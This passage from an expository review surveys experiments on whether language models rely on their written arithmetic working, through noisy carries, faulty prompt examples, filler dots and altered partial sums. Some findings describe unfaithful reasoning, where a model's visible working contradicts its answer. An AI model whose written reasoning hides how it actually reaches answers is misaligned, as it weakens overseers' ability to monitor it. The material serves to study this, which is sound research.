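| Correct working | 2, carry 1 | 7, carry 1 | 5, carry 1 | 1572 |
| Random carries | 2, carry 0 | 7, carry 0 | 5, carry 1 | 1572 |
| Random sum digits | 0, carry 1 | 9, carry 1 | 9, carry 1 | 1572 |
| Both random | 8, carry 1 | 1, carry 0 | 2, carry 1 | 1572 |

With correct steps, the model reached 100% accuracy after 2,000 training examples. With random values in the steps, it needed more examples but still reached full accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model can use the information in the steps and can also gradually learn to add while ignoring noise in them.

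The version with both values random is the clearest case. Its training data taught the model to write arbitrary digits after the question, so the digits it writes for a new sum contain no information about the numbers to be added. The model must therefore compute the correct answer internally, from the operands. A network of this size can do that for three-digit numbers. When Lee and colleagues trained one on sums with no working, it reached 97.76% accuracy with 10,000 examples, provided a marker symbol showed where each sum began and ended.

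The other two versions leave useful text in place. If only the carries are random, the model can copy its answer from the correct sum digits, apart from a leading 1. If only the sum digits are random, it can get each answer digit by adding two digits and a correct written carry. So the model could rely heavily on the working and still be fully accurate in both cases.

The experiment also doesn't show that a model trained on correct carries ignores them. Training only on random carries favors a method that ignores them, since reading them doesn't help. If the carries are correct, the network can learn an easier method that uses them, because each line then depends on only two digits and one carry. The two networks may therefore add in different ways even though they have the same architecture.

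The extra examples needed under noise suggest that the network trained on correct carries uses the carries it writes. But correct carries in the training text also give the network practice at computing carries, which could speed up learning even if the final answer doesn't depend on the written ones. The multiplication network of Bai and colleagues similarly improved when they trained it to predict running totals that it never wrote down. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change a carry in the working of a model trained on correct ones.

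In one of Lee and colleagues' error cases, the answer does follow the written working. They trained a model on detailed scratchpads for numbers of up to three digits and then asked it for 8465 + 3541, which is 12,006. The model copied the numbers into its scratchpad as 846 and 351, added those correctly column by column, and answered 1197. But it had never learned to add four-digit numbers, so it probably had no internal answer that could conflict with the written one.

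When the researchers supplied every step of the working correctly, the model still dropped a digit and answered 1206. Sums of three-digit numbers never have more than four digits, so the model may have learned to write answers no longer than that.

### How a written sum digit reveals the carry

In the version with random carries, the model needs the carry from the units to write the correct sum digit for the tens, but the written carry is random. The model can do without the written carry because the sum digits already contain the same information.

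In the notation used earlier, the written digit is $y_i = (s_i + c_i) \bmod 10$, where $s_i = a_i + b_i$ leaves out the carry. Therefore

$$c_i = (y_i - s_i) \bmod 10.$$

So we can find the carry by comparing the written digit with $(a_i + b_i) \bmod 10$. If they are equal, no carry came in. If the written digit is one higher, counting 0 as one higher than 9, a carry did. The carry out of the column follows:

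$$c_{i+1} = 1 \iff s_i \ge 10 \ \text{ or }\ (s_i = 9 \text{ and } y_i = 0).$$

In 167 + 338, the tens digits sum to 9 but the written digit is 0. A 1 must therefore have come from the units, making the tens total 10, so 1 carries to the hundreds, where 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. The model can work out the carry into the hundreds from the tens column alone.

This only works if the model writes the units first. Lee and colleagues also trained models in a "reversed" format, with no scratchpad, in which the answer to 167 + 338, 505, is written from the units upward. They prove that such a model needs only the digits of the current column and the carry from the one before. The written digits act as a minimal scratchpad, with the carries implied. A long run of columns that sum to 9 is no longer an obstacle, because each written 9 or 0 shows whether there is a carry into the next column. In the ordinary format,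 the model writes the leading digit first, with no earlier answer digits to draw on.

### Wrong digits earlier in the answer

Because the reversed digits carry this information, we can test whether a model uses it. Lee and colleagues took two models trained on three-digit addition without noise, one in the ordinary format and one in the reversed format. They placed two answer digits in the output and recorded the next digit the model wrote. In one test, both digits were random wrong ones. In the other, only the second was wrong, and only by 1. The table gives the share of next digits that matched the true digit and the share that were within 1 of it (counting 9 and 0 as neighbours).

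| Change to the earlier digits | Ordinary format, exact | Ordinary format, within 1 | Reversed format, exact | Reversed format, within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both random | 49.88% | 61.55% | 81.26% | 100% |
| Second digit off by 1 | 99.85% | 100% | 90.47% | 100% |

For the reversed model, the digit being tested is the hundreds digit. It equals the sum of two operand digits plus a carry of 0 or 1, so a model that adds the operand digits correctly can't be off by more than 1, however wrong the earlier digits are. The 100% figures fit this, and the errors are all carry errors.

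The written tens digit matters for the carry only when the tens digits in the question sum to 9, which happens in 10% of random sums. Any other total determines the carry by itself. A model that used the written digit only when the total was 9 would therefore still be right at least 90% of the time under random noise. The reversed model scored 81.26%, so in roughly 9% of sums or more, the wrong written digit caused a carry error even though the question alone determined the carry.

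The off-by-one test supports the same conclusion. When the tens sum to 9, the true written digit is 9 or 0. Shifting it by 1 gives the digit for the opposite carry about half the time, which should produce errors in about 5% of sums, but the model made errors in 9.5%. It may use a shortcut that depends on the written digit more than the arithmetic requires. For instance, a written digit smaller than the digits being added usually means the column overflowed, as when 6 + 8 gives 4. This shortcut works well on correct text but goes wrong on random text.

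The model that writes in the ordinary order is harder to interpret. If the answer has three digits, the next digit is the units digit. Its correct value is the last digit of the sum of two operand digits, so it doesn't depend on a carry or on anything written earlier. Random noise nevertheless cut exact accuracy to about half. Lee and colleagues attribute this to complex dependencies on the digits already written. Those dependencies are not steps of addition, so false digits can disrupt an answer even when the arithmetic doesn't depend on them. This is another reason to prefer the follow rate to a fall in accuracy.

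### Faulty worked examples in a prompt

Large models can learn a procedure from a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training. In 2022, several groups tested whether those examples have to be correct.

Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, removed parts of the working from three examples of column addition and gave them to Codex, an OpenAI model trained for programming. Removing the written digits and carries reduced accuracy considerably. Accuracy also fell when they removed the label that marked the carry in each column sum. Without it, the model had to infer which number in a sum such as 1 + 8 + 9 was the carry. Changing "I am a perfect calculator" to "I am a robot" at the start of the prompt made little or no difference. They tested only 100 sums of each length and ask readers to check the results with more data.

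The scratchpad helped only when the digits were separated by commas, an unfamiliar format. When the numbers were written normally, Codex did better with plain question-and-answer examples than with the scratchpad. It had presumably learned to add normally written numbers from its training text, and the columns interfered with that.

Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, put errors into the examples. They wrote out three additions in detail, with an equation for each carry, because a bare scratchpad leaves the rule ambiguous. One example doesn't show whether the tens column carries because its digits sum to more than 9 or because it is the second column. Codex added numbers almost perfectly for answers of up to 19 digits, though the answers in the examples had at most five.

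Zhou and colleagues changed the second digit in the equations that add a column, leaving everything else as it was. Accuracy fell a little when a minority of the steps had errors, and to nearly 0% when every step did. They conclude that the model follows the procedure in the prompt and doesn't just imitate its layout, since it could infer the rule from the remaining correct steps in the first case but had none in the second.

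This is strong evidence that the examples' content matters. It is weaker evidence about how the model uses its own working, because a fall to 0% does not show whether the wrong answers were the ones the faulty procedure would produce. Zhou and colleagues also report that, with correct examples, every intermediate step was right whenever the final answer was right. If the answers did not depend on the working, some right answers should follow faulty steps.

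On word problems, faulty examples hurt performance far less. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the examples for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, so that the reasoning was invalid. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution is 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, adds 10 + 35 = 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

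A version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, answered 800 problems with each kind of prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answers only, no working | 15.4% |
| Valid working | 48.5% |
| Invalid working | 39.5% |
| Steps out of order | 23.1% |
| Working unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

The model did not copy the bad reasoning. Its working looked the same as it did after valid examples, and nearly all its correct answers followed from valid steps. So the result shows that this model already knew how to solve such problems and needed the examples mainly as a cue to write out relevant steps in order. It does not show that a model can reach the right answer through invalid working. By contrast, Codex had to get the procedure itself from the prompt when it did long column addition in an unusual, highly detailed layout. The word-problem result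 resembles one from Lee and colleagues, who found that wrong sums in the prompt raised the accuracy of a small model already trained on addition almost as much as correct sums did, since either kind showed the format.

These models date from 2022. Later models, trained to write long reasoning before they answer, can be led into wrong steps by correct examples in the prompt. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes cases in which such models treated an example as if it were the question and copied its steps or even its conclusion. In one case, the example was about forming two numbers from the digits 1 to 8, and a model applied the example's trick to a different problem with the same digits, where it did not fit.

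### Reasoning traces with corrupted numbers

Reasoning models are trained on long solutions that include false starts, checks and corrections. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the numbers in these solutions have to be right. They took 4,618 correct solutions to maths problems, written by the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, an open model that already solved many such problems. They then repeated the training on damaged copies of the solutions. The scores below are averages over four sets of maths problems, from school to olympiad level.

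| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 20% of digits replaced at random | 64.5% |
| 50% of digits replaced | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |

The model kept most of the gain from training on the solutions even when 70% of the digits were random and text such as "1+1=3" was common. Shuffling the steps eliminated the entire gain. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters but the content of individual steps matters little. The small differences in the table call for some caution because one of the four sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.8 points.

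The cliff between 70% and 100% says something about why the damage was so mild. Suppose a corrupted digit is replaced with a random one from 0 to 9, and a share $p$ of digits is corrupted. Then the digit on the page is the right one with probability

$$(1 - p) + \frac{p}{10}.$$

At $p = 0.7$, the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time. The correct digit is still by far the best guess, so a model that can do the arithmetic loses little by continuing to write it. At $p = 1$, every digit has a 10% chance, and a model can do no better than writing digits at random. Li and colleagues describe applying the procedure to every digit of a solution, so the final answers in the fully corrupted data were presumably random too.

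This explains the difference from Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which a model trained on entirely random working still learned to add. There the final answer was always correct, and the sums were short enough for the network to learn directly. It also means the 62.0% is not evidence that the trained model reached its answers through false numbers, since it may well have written mostly true ones. Like invalid examples in prompts, corrupted training data tests what a model needs to be shown, which is very little if the model already knows arithmetic.

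### Dots in place of working

A stricter test of whether room to compute is enough replaces the working with meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, before the model answers. The dots contain no carries for later steps to use, but the network still performs a full computation at each one, and later positions can draw on the internal results.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a network can learn to use this room. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in each position, and 10 counts as 0. The worked solution lists the sum of every pair, and the model then looks for a third string that cancels one of the sums.

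A Llama-type network with 34 million parameters was trained from scratch on 10 million examples, half showing the pair sums and half showing dots in their place. On lists of 12 strings, it reached 100% accuracy after dots alone. A network trained to answer immediately got 66%, close to chance on this task, despite training for five times as long. On lists of six strings, both networks solved the task.

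The model seems to have done useful computation at the dots. Pfau and colleagues froze all but the last attention layer of the trained network, then retrained that layer with access to fewer of the dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots available and reached 98% with 60% of them. The network may plausibly compute one pair sum at each dot, search in the next layer for a string that cancels that sum, and check at the final position whether any search succeeded.

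This method works because no pair sum depends on another. Dots add positions that compute in parallel, but they don't add layers. The network reads a written digit back in at the bottom layer, so it can use all its layers for the next step. This is why, in theory, written steps can take a transformer beyond the class TC⁰, while no reasonable number of dots can. In the school method of addition, each carry depends on the one before, so dots can't simply replace the written columns. A network would have to use them for the parallel rule, which checks all possible sources of a carry at once.

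Learning to use filler dots in this way appears to be difficult. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots only, without the worked pair sums, accuracy stayed at about 71%. When they included ordinary worked solutions, in which later steps depend on earlier results, the network failed to benefit from dots in eight of nine runs. Column working has the same dependence between steps, so a model that has seen many written columns probably would not learn to use dots from them. Pfau and colleagues also doubt that integer addition is complex enough for large models to gain from filler.

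Results for commercial models in 2023 supported this pessimism. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than with an immediate answer on common question-answering and maths tests. Newer models benefit somewhat. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks that require silently working out an intermediate value. One task, "2-fact addition", apparently asks for the sum of two numbers that the model must first recall. On it, fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and fifty counting tokens (numbers unrelated to the question) raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a task about the position of letters, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70%.

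The filler's position mattered, since dots before the question gave no gain. We would expect this if the model computes at the dots, because the computation at each position can use only earlier text. The researchers also report gains for reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5 when they forced it to skip its reasoning stage. The prompts included five examples that used filler, but the effect also appeared when the models wrote the dots themselves.

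So meaningless text can now help some large models with small sums, even when they haven't been specially trained to use it. The gain is modest, and even with filler, both models got more than 60% of the two-fact additions wrong. These tasks also differ from column addition, because the difficulty is at least partly in recalling the numbers, and no carry has to pass through a long row of columns.

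## When does changing a written carry or partial result change the final answer?

The more direct test is to change a number in the model's working partway through a problem and let the model finish. A small model trained on column multiplication usually gives an answer that follows from the altered number. Larger models solving word problems often still reach the right answer.

### Altered carries in column multiplication

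Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on long multiplication. They generated 100,000 problems for each combination of factor lengths and kept a tenth for testing.

The working multiplies the first number by one digit of the second at a time. For 3773 × 6821, it multiplies 3773 by 1, then by 20, 800 and 6000, using one row for each. Each row goes through the columns from right to left, in lines such as "7*8=56, digit 8, carry 5" (adding the 2 carried from the previous column to 56 gives 58), and ends with its product. The model then adds the four products two at a time and states the final result.

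The model was nearly perfect with this working, but when it had to answer directly, it struggled from 3-by-3-digit problems upward and failed completely on larger ones. When Zhu and colleagues removed "Calculate", "digit", "carry" and the other words from the training examples, a model trained on the bare numbers and symbols did as well or better. Accuracy also held up when they replaced each column's digit and carry with a single vector that the network produced and then read back in. The model seems to need the stored values, but they don't have to be in a particular form.

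The intervention used 4-by-4-digit problems. It replaced one number in the model's own working with a different random number of the same length, deleted everything after it, and let the model complete the rest. The altered number could be a digit or carry in a row, a row's product in the final addition, a running sum, or the stated final result.

One of their examples contains the row 8493 × 7, where they changed the first carry from 2 to 4.

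| Column | Product | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 × 7 = 21 | digit 1, carry 2 | digit 1, carry 4 |
| Tens | 9 × 7 = 63 | 63 + 2 = 65: digit 5, carry 6 | 63 + 4 = 67: digit 7, carry 6 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 7 = 28 | 28 + 6 = 34: digit 4, carry 3 | 28 + 6 = 34: digit 4, carry 3 |
| Thousands | 8 × 7 = 56 | 56 + 3 = 59: digit 9, carry 5 | 56 + 3 = 59: digit 9, carry 5 |
| Row | | 59451 | 59471 |

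The model wrote the row as 59471. Carrying an extra 2 into the tens adds 20 to the row, so the final product should also rise by 20. The model used the false carry even though the line containing it still began "3*7=21".

Zhu and colleagues calculated the counterfactual answer for each altered problem and checked whether the model's output matched it. The output matched in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, a follow rate of 74%. We would expect a high rate, since the model could not multiply numbers of this size without written steps.

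The 74% combines all the kinds of altered number, so it does not measure reliance on carries alone. When the altered number is the stated final result, for example, the model can succeed just by copying it.

### The shortcut that skips the carries

Zhu and colleagues sorted the failures into five types.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual answer | 7,383 | 73.8% |
| Shortcut error | 1,291 | 12.9% |
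| Addition error | 767 | 7.7% |
| Reconstruction error | 496 | 5.0% |
| Copy error | 6 | 0.1% |
| Miscellaneous | 56 | 0.6% |

Shortcut errors mostly occur when one of the numbers being multiplied is 0 or 1. In the row 7967 × 1000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 changed the next digit as the false carry required, but the model still wrote the correct product, 7967000, at the end of the row. It had apparently copied 7967 and appended the zeros instead of using the digits it had just written. If the 9 had gone into the tens column, those digits would have given 8057000.

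So a carry can influence the next written digit without influencing the answer. A test that checked only the next digit would have counted this case as a success.

The model probably took this shortcut, ignoring its columns, in most rows that multiply by 0 or 1. About 18% of the digits in a random four-digit number are 0 or 1 (the leading digit can't be 0), so if the altered numbers were spread evenly across the rows, about 18% of them would be in such rows. Shortcut errors occurred in 12.9% of all interventions, and that total includes some interventions outside the rows.

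In a reconstruction error, a row's product also conflicts with its digits, but no such easy shortcut explains the conflict. The model may have recalculated the row from the question, or it may have made a mistake. In an addition error, the model adds the row products incorrectly, and in a copy error, it miscopies a row product into the final addition. The model was nearly perfect on unaltered problems, so the alteration probably caused most of the addition errors, but they don't necessarily show that the model had worked out the true product internally. Without the shortcut errors, the follow rate would be 85%.

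### Word problems in 2023 and 2024

In earlier experiments on word problems, altering numbers in the working changed the final answer much less often. Those experiments used general chat models, and the working was in ordinary sentences and equations rather than columns.

Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, collected models' correct solutions to GSM8K problems, changed one random number in the working by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. A model that followed the altered working would almost always have given a wrong answer. GPT-4 still gave the right answer 68% of the time, a version of GPT-4 without chat training 63%, and GPT-3.5 33%. Each test started with 100 problems and kept only those the model had solved, so GPT-3.5's figure probably comes from about 43 problems.

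Gao suggests that the models may have treated the altered number as a typo or calculated the answer internally, but does not determine which. As one reader commented, the test is also flawed because some of the altered numbers were copies of numbers in the question. A model can easily look those up again, so ignoring a false copy is weak evidence about whether it relies on its written calculations.

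Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, altered only calculated results in the working and checked whether the model gave the answer that followed from the altered result. In one problem, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 loose ones. Tan changed the result of 6 × 20 from 120 to 206, and Google's PaLM Bison then calculated 206 + 67 = 273.

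Tan used 27 GSM8K problems that three models had all solved with fully correct working, and made 1,323 to 1,403 changes per model. Some of these changed numbers in the question, which creates no contradiction and so mainly tests how well the model calculates.

| Model | Accuracy when asked for the answer only | Follow rate, number changed in the question | Follow rate, result changed in the working |
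|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.8% | 94.8% | 60.3% |
| Cohere Command | 6.1% | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| PaLM Bison | 17.3% | 81.1% | 80.3% |

Command followed changes to its working 66.3% of the time and did no better when the question itself changed, so its failures were probably ordinary mistakes rather than a sign that it relied only partly on the working. GPT-3.5 scored 34 points lower when the change was in its working than when it was in the question. Tan found that it often ignored the altered number, and sometimes pointed out a mistake and corrected it. The comparison is rough, since a changed question leaves more arithmetic to do than a changed intermediate result. GPT-3.5 was also the best of the three without written working, although its 45.8% is somewhat inflated because it often wrote steps when Tan hadn't asked for them.

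### Can the model redo the step by itself?

A model can still answer correctly after a false number in its working only if it can get the true number some other way. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) found that supplying correct working raised GPT-4's accuracy by 6 points in multiplication and 5 points on GSM8K, but not in addition. GPT-4 probably needed little help with addition, though its accuracy there was already near 100% and had little room to rise whether or not the model used the working. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the working affected the answers to addition problems as well.

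Whether a model recovers from an altered number often depends on whether it can redo that one step, which is easier than solving the whole problem. Gao found that GPT-4 recovered 65% of the time on problems it could not solve without written working. It could not have had the final answer ready from the question, but it could recalculate the altered step from the lines above it and then write out the rest.

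In a later replication with a wider range of models, *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to each of 100 GSM8K problems, either correct or with one false equation, and asked them to complete it. Six of the models scored as follows.

| Model | Correct beginning | One false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
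| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

When a partial result was changed to a wrong value, small models usually got the final answer wrong, and large models usually still got it right. GPT-4o-mini, given 42 + 14 = 54, halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash, given 40 − 7 = 89, labeled the error a typo and used 33. Mistral Large set out to correct any mistakes and recalculated everything, but didn't identify which number was wrong.

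These drops in accuracy are not follow rates, and a gap of a few points between the large models could be due to chance. The models also seem to have treated the text as someone else's work, since Gemini called it "the partial solution" when it corrected the typo. A model may check someone else's arithmetic more carefully than its own.

### Does a later line need the number?

Some false numbers have no effect because nothing later depends on them. Zhu and colleagues also trained their model on a grid problem, where it must find the path from the top left corner to the bottom right that collects the largest total, moving only right or down. The working fills in a second grid. Each cell $D_{i,j}$ holds the best total so far, which is the number there, $w_{i,j}$, plus the larger of the totals above and to the left:

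$$D_{i,j} = w_{i,j} + \max(D_{i-1,j},\ D_{i,j-1}).$$

The follow rate was considerably higher on the grid problem than in multiplication, but part of the higher rate may come from changes that don't affect the answer. At most cells, the formula discards the smaller of two totals, so a changed total sometimes has no effect. In one 5-by-5 grid from the study, the third total in the top row is 79 and the final answer is 498. If we change the 79 to 72 and work out the rest correctly, the answer is still 498. Any output that matches the simulated one counts as a success, so a model that ignored the 72 would also succeed.

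If a model follows the column multiplication procedure, every digit and carry affects the row's product. The shortcut with 1s bypasses the procedure, so it doesn't need those digits and carries.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, checked by hand that each number they altered in their word problems mattered to the answer, and varied how the surrounding text supported it. When they altered GPT-4's solutions to GSM8K problems, the model still reached the right answer in 95.0% of cases if the altered number was copied from earlier text, 78.6% if it was newly calculated, and 26.5% if they altered a calculated number together with its next appearance. Each group had 224 to 279 problems.

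A false result influences the final answer much more once a later line has repeated it. This often happens in a column-and-carry scratchpad, because a false carry produces a false digit in the next column. If the experimenter changes both, they agree, and the scratchpad contains less evidence that either is wrong.

Models can also use a false number in one step but not in another. In one example from Yee and colleagues, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. They changed Samantha's amount from $125 to $123 in both places where it appeared. The model then used the false number to calculate Daisy's amount, getting $173, but used the true $125 for Samantha in the total and answered $398. The correct total is $400, and using $123 throughout would have given $396.

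### Can the model see the error?

Yee and colleagues also compared small and large errors by adding either 1 or 101 to the same calculated number. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 79% of the small errors and 98% of the large ones, Claude 3 Opus from 68% and 90%, and Llama-3 70B from 32% and 79%. A wrong carry in column addition can only be off by 1, like the small errors, which the models were more likely to follow.

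Recovery also depended on how reliable the rest of the text looked. Replacing ten random letters or other non-numerical characters before the error raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K from 70% to 99%, although the typos gave no information about the arithmetic. GPT-4's rate rose from 79% to 83%, and Llama-3's from 42% to 52%. Explicitly instructing Opus to notice and fix mistakes raised its rate only to 77%.

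The models also recovered in different ways. After the small errors, GPT-4 corrected the number in writing or recalculated it in 51% of all cases, and reached the right answer without a visible correction in another 28%. Claude 3 Opus visibly corrected the number in under 3% of cases and reached the right answer without doing so in 65%, so when it recovered, its written working usually contradicted its answer.

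A model's activations may well contain the information needed to detect an altered sum. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) could read both the answer a model was about to give and the correct answer from its activations during three-digit addition, even when the two differed. Probes trained on such differences predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model was right. Probe results don't prove that the model itself compares the two answers.

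The 8493 × 7 model used the false carry even though the true product, 21, was written beside it. It had trained only on correct multiplications in a fixed layout, with no examples of self-contradictory lines or corrections. Chat models have trained on many examples of both, and reasoning models such as GPT-OSS-20B routinely write checks and corrections. This difference in training probably explains much of the gap between the multiplication and word-problem results.

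### Teaching a model to correct its carries

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach models to correct their own errors. They trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 4-digit multiplication, using written working that lists the row products and adds them up without separate columns. In a fifth of the examples, they inserted one to four errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

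Half the errors in addition steps were carry errors that turned a column total of 9 into 10, or 10 into 9. In 9872 + 86380 = 96252, the leftmost column totals 9 including the carry, and treating it as 10 gives 106252.

To test the trained models, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and had the models continue. The version based on Qwen2.5, a model specialised in maths, corrected 99% of inserted errors. When the errors came from a matching model trained only on correct examples, it flagged 78% but corrected only 40%. Even after flagging a mistake, the models often repeated the same wrong number.

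The inserted errors were not too artificial in kind, since the procedure that generated them could exactly reproduce over 95% of the twin models' errors. A more likely explanation is that the calculations one model gets wrong are also hard for another model trained in almost the same way. The second model may detect an error but still be unable to work out the right number.

The same issue affects every test in which an experimenter picks a problem the model has solved and inserts an error. The model has already shown it can do the steps in these problems, so it has the best chance of recovering. When a model writes a wrong carry on its own, the step was probably hard for it, and the wrong carry is more likely to end up in the answer.

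## What does a reasoning model do when a step of its addition is altered?

Chat models solving word problems sometimes corrected an altered number and sometimes used it, and their text alone rarely showed why. Kang and colleagues therefore examined both the text and the internal workings of the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. In four experiments, they altered numbers in the model's additions and concluded that the alteration itself changes how much the model relies on its written steps.

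The manuscript is Kang's master's project at Brown University. It is labeled "Submitted to COLM 2026", a conference on language models, but may not have been accepted. The researchers plan to release their code after review, and no other group appears to have published a replication or reply yet.

### Running totals instead of carries

Nearly all of the results concern place-value working, which contains no written carries. When the researchers told the model to "add two numbers stepwise", it split the second number into hundreds, tens and units and added each part to a running total. For 167 + 338, the working would look like this:

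| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Breakdown | 167 + 338 = 167 + 300 + 30 + 8 |
| Adding the hundreds | 167 + 300 = 467 |
| Adding the tens | 467 + 30 = 497 |
| Adding the units | 497 + 8 = 505 |
| Stating the sum | So the sum is 505. |
| Preparing the reply | In final, output only "505". |

Both carries in this sum happen inside 497 + 8 = 505, which the model does in one step. So the experiments can show whether it relies on its partial sums, but not whether it would rely on a written "carry 1".

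The model's own working varied a little. For some sums it added the last two digits together or checked its work. The researchers therefore wrote a fixed template and filled it with 256 pairs of three-digit numbers, so the working they altered was forced text rather than the model's own.

The altered numbers came from the working for a second sum, which differed only in the hundreds digit of its second number. For 167 + 338, the second sum could be 167 + 438, with running totals of 567, 597 and 605. An altered total is therefore wrong by at least 100, whereas a carry lost from the units column makes a sum wrong by only 10. Yee and colleagues found that models recover from large errors more often than from small ones, so models may catch these changes more easily than a typical carrying mistake.

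### Altering one number and reading the next step

In the first experiment, the researchers changed one number used in a step and recorded the model's result for that step. For example, they might change 467 to 567 so that the working reads "167 + 300 = 467, 567 + 30 =". The model writes 597, the counterfactual result, if it uses the altered 567, and 497 if it gets the value some other way.

On average, the model gave the result implied by the altered step 39.3% of the time. When adding the tens, it did so 21.1% of the time (54 of 256 sums). When stating the sum, it only had to copy the number at the end of the previous line, and it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original. If the average weights all five steps equally, the model followed the alteration about 42% of the time on average across the other three.

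Kang and colleagues infer from the copying result that, at least half the time, the model had reached its answer independently of the working. I don't think this follows. In our example, the line before would read "497 + 8 = 605", and the model could recover 505 by redoing that addition, which is part of the working. The researchers later found that this step draws on a variety of sources of the original answer.

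The model often gave some probability to both the counterfactual and the original result of the same step, so most steps were only partly causal. Altering a step may shift the balance between two computations that are both running.

### Why 21% can become 100%

The running total appears twice before the model adds the tens, once as the result of one addition and once as the start of the next. The researchers altered each of these, together with the numbers that lead up to them. The table shows how the changes would look for 167 + 338.

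| What they altered | Text just before the model adds the tens | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the next addition | 167 + 300 = 467, 567 + 30 = | 21.1% |
| Result of the last addition | 167 + 300 = 567, 467 + 30 = | 9.4% |
| Both | 167 + 300 = 567, 567 + 30 = | 100.0% |
| Hundreds being added | 167 + 400 = 467, 467 + 30 = | 0.0% |
| Hundreds and result | 167 + 400 = 567, 467 + 30 = | 0.4% |
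| Hundreds and start | 167 + 400 = 467, 567 + 30 = | 52.7% |
| Breakdown, hundreds and result | 167 + 400 = 567, 467 + 30 = | 19.5% |
| Breakdown, hundreds and start | 167 + 400 = 467, 567 + 30 = | 58.8% |

In the last two rows, the breakdown further up also has 400 in place of 300.

When both totals were wrong in the same way, the model used the wrong total in all 256 sums, even though the equation just before was plainly false and the original question was still in the text.

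When the two totals disagreed, the model's result usually followed neither. The researchers estimate how often from two conditions. When only the start of the next addition is altered, 21.1% of results follow it. When the breakdown, the hundreds and the result are altered but the start is not, 19.5% follow them. These add up to 40.6%, and the researchers attribute the remaining 59% or so to the question itself, which neither change touched. The estimate assumes that each result depends on a single source, although the probabilities suggest that several usually contribute.

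Kang and colleagues call this "a clear case of justification", in which the model works out from the question what the partial sum has to be. But the model seems to rely on the question only when the written numbers contradict each other. When they agree, it follows them even if they are wrong. It therefore seems to be using the question to settle a conflict between two figures, more than defending an answer it already knows. The two totals agree in an ordinary run, so the 100% row is probably a better guide to such runs than the 21.1% row.

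The same thing happened at the end of the working. When the researchers altered only the last mention of the sum, in "output only '505'", the model always gave the original sum. When they also altered the mention before it, in "the sum is 505", the model gave the altered number in 254 of 256 cases. This fits Yee and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 recovered far less often when an altered result had already been repeated.

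### Letting the model continue

In the second experiment, the model could write the rest of the working itself. The researchers altered each of the 256 sums at 12 positions, which gave 3,072 continuations. Two people labelled 60 of them, covering all 12 positions for each of five sums, and agreed on four categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, then labelled all 3,072.

| Category | What the model does | Human labels (60) | Model labels (3,072) |
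|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow Through | Uses the altered number and gets a wrong sum | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | Adds a step that makes up the difference | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Keeps the error in the working but gives the correct sum | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The paper has an example of each:

- In a Correction, the altered working said that 112 + 100 was 812. The model added a question mark, wrote "Wait", gave 212 instead, and went on to the correct sum, 268.
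- In a Follow Through, the sum was 252 + 175, and the running total after adding the tens was 822 instead of 422. The model added the remaining 5 and answered 827.
- In a Recovery, again with 252 + 175, the breakdown started with 500 where it should have had 100. The model subtracted 325, which brings 500 back to 175, and reached the correct sum, 427.
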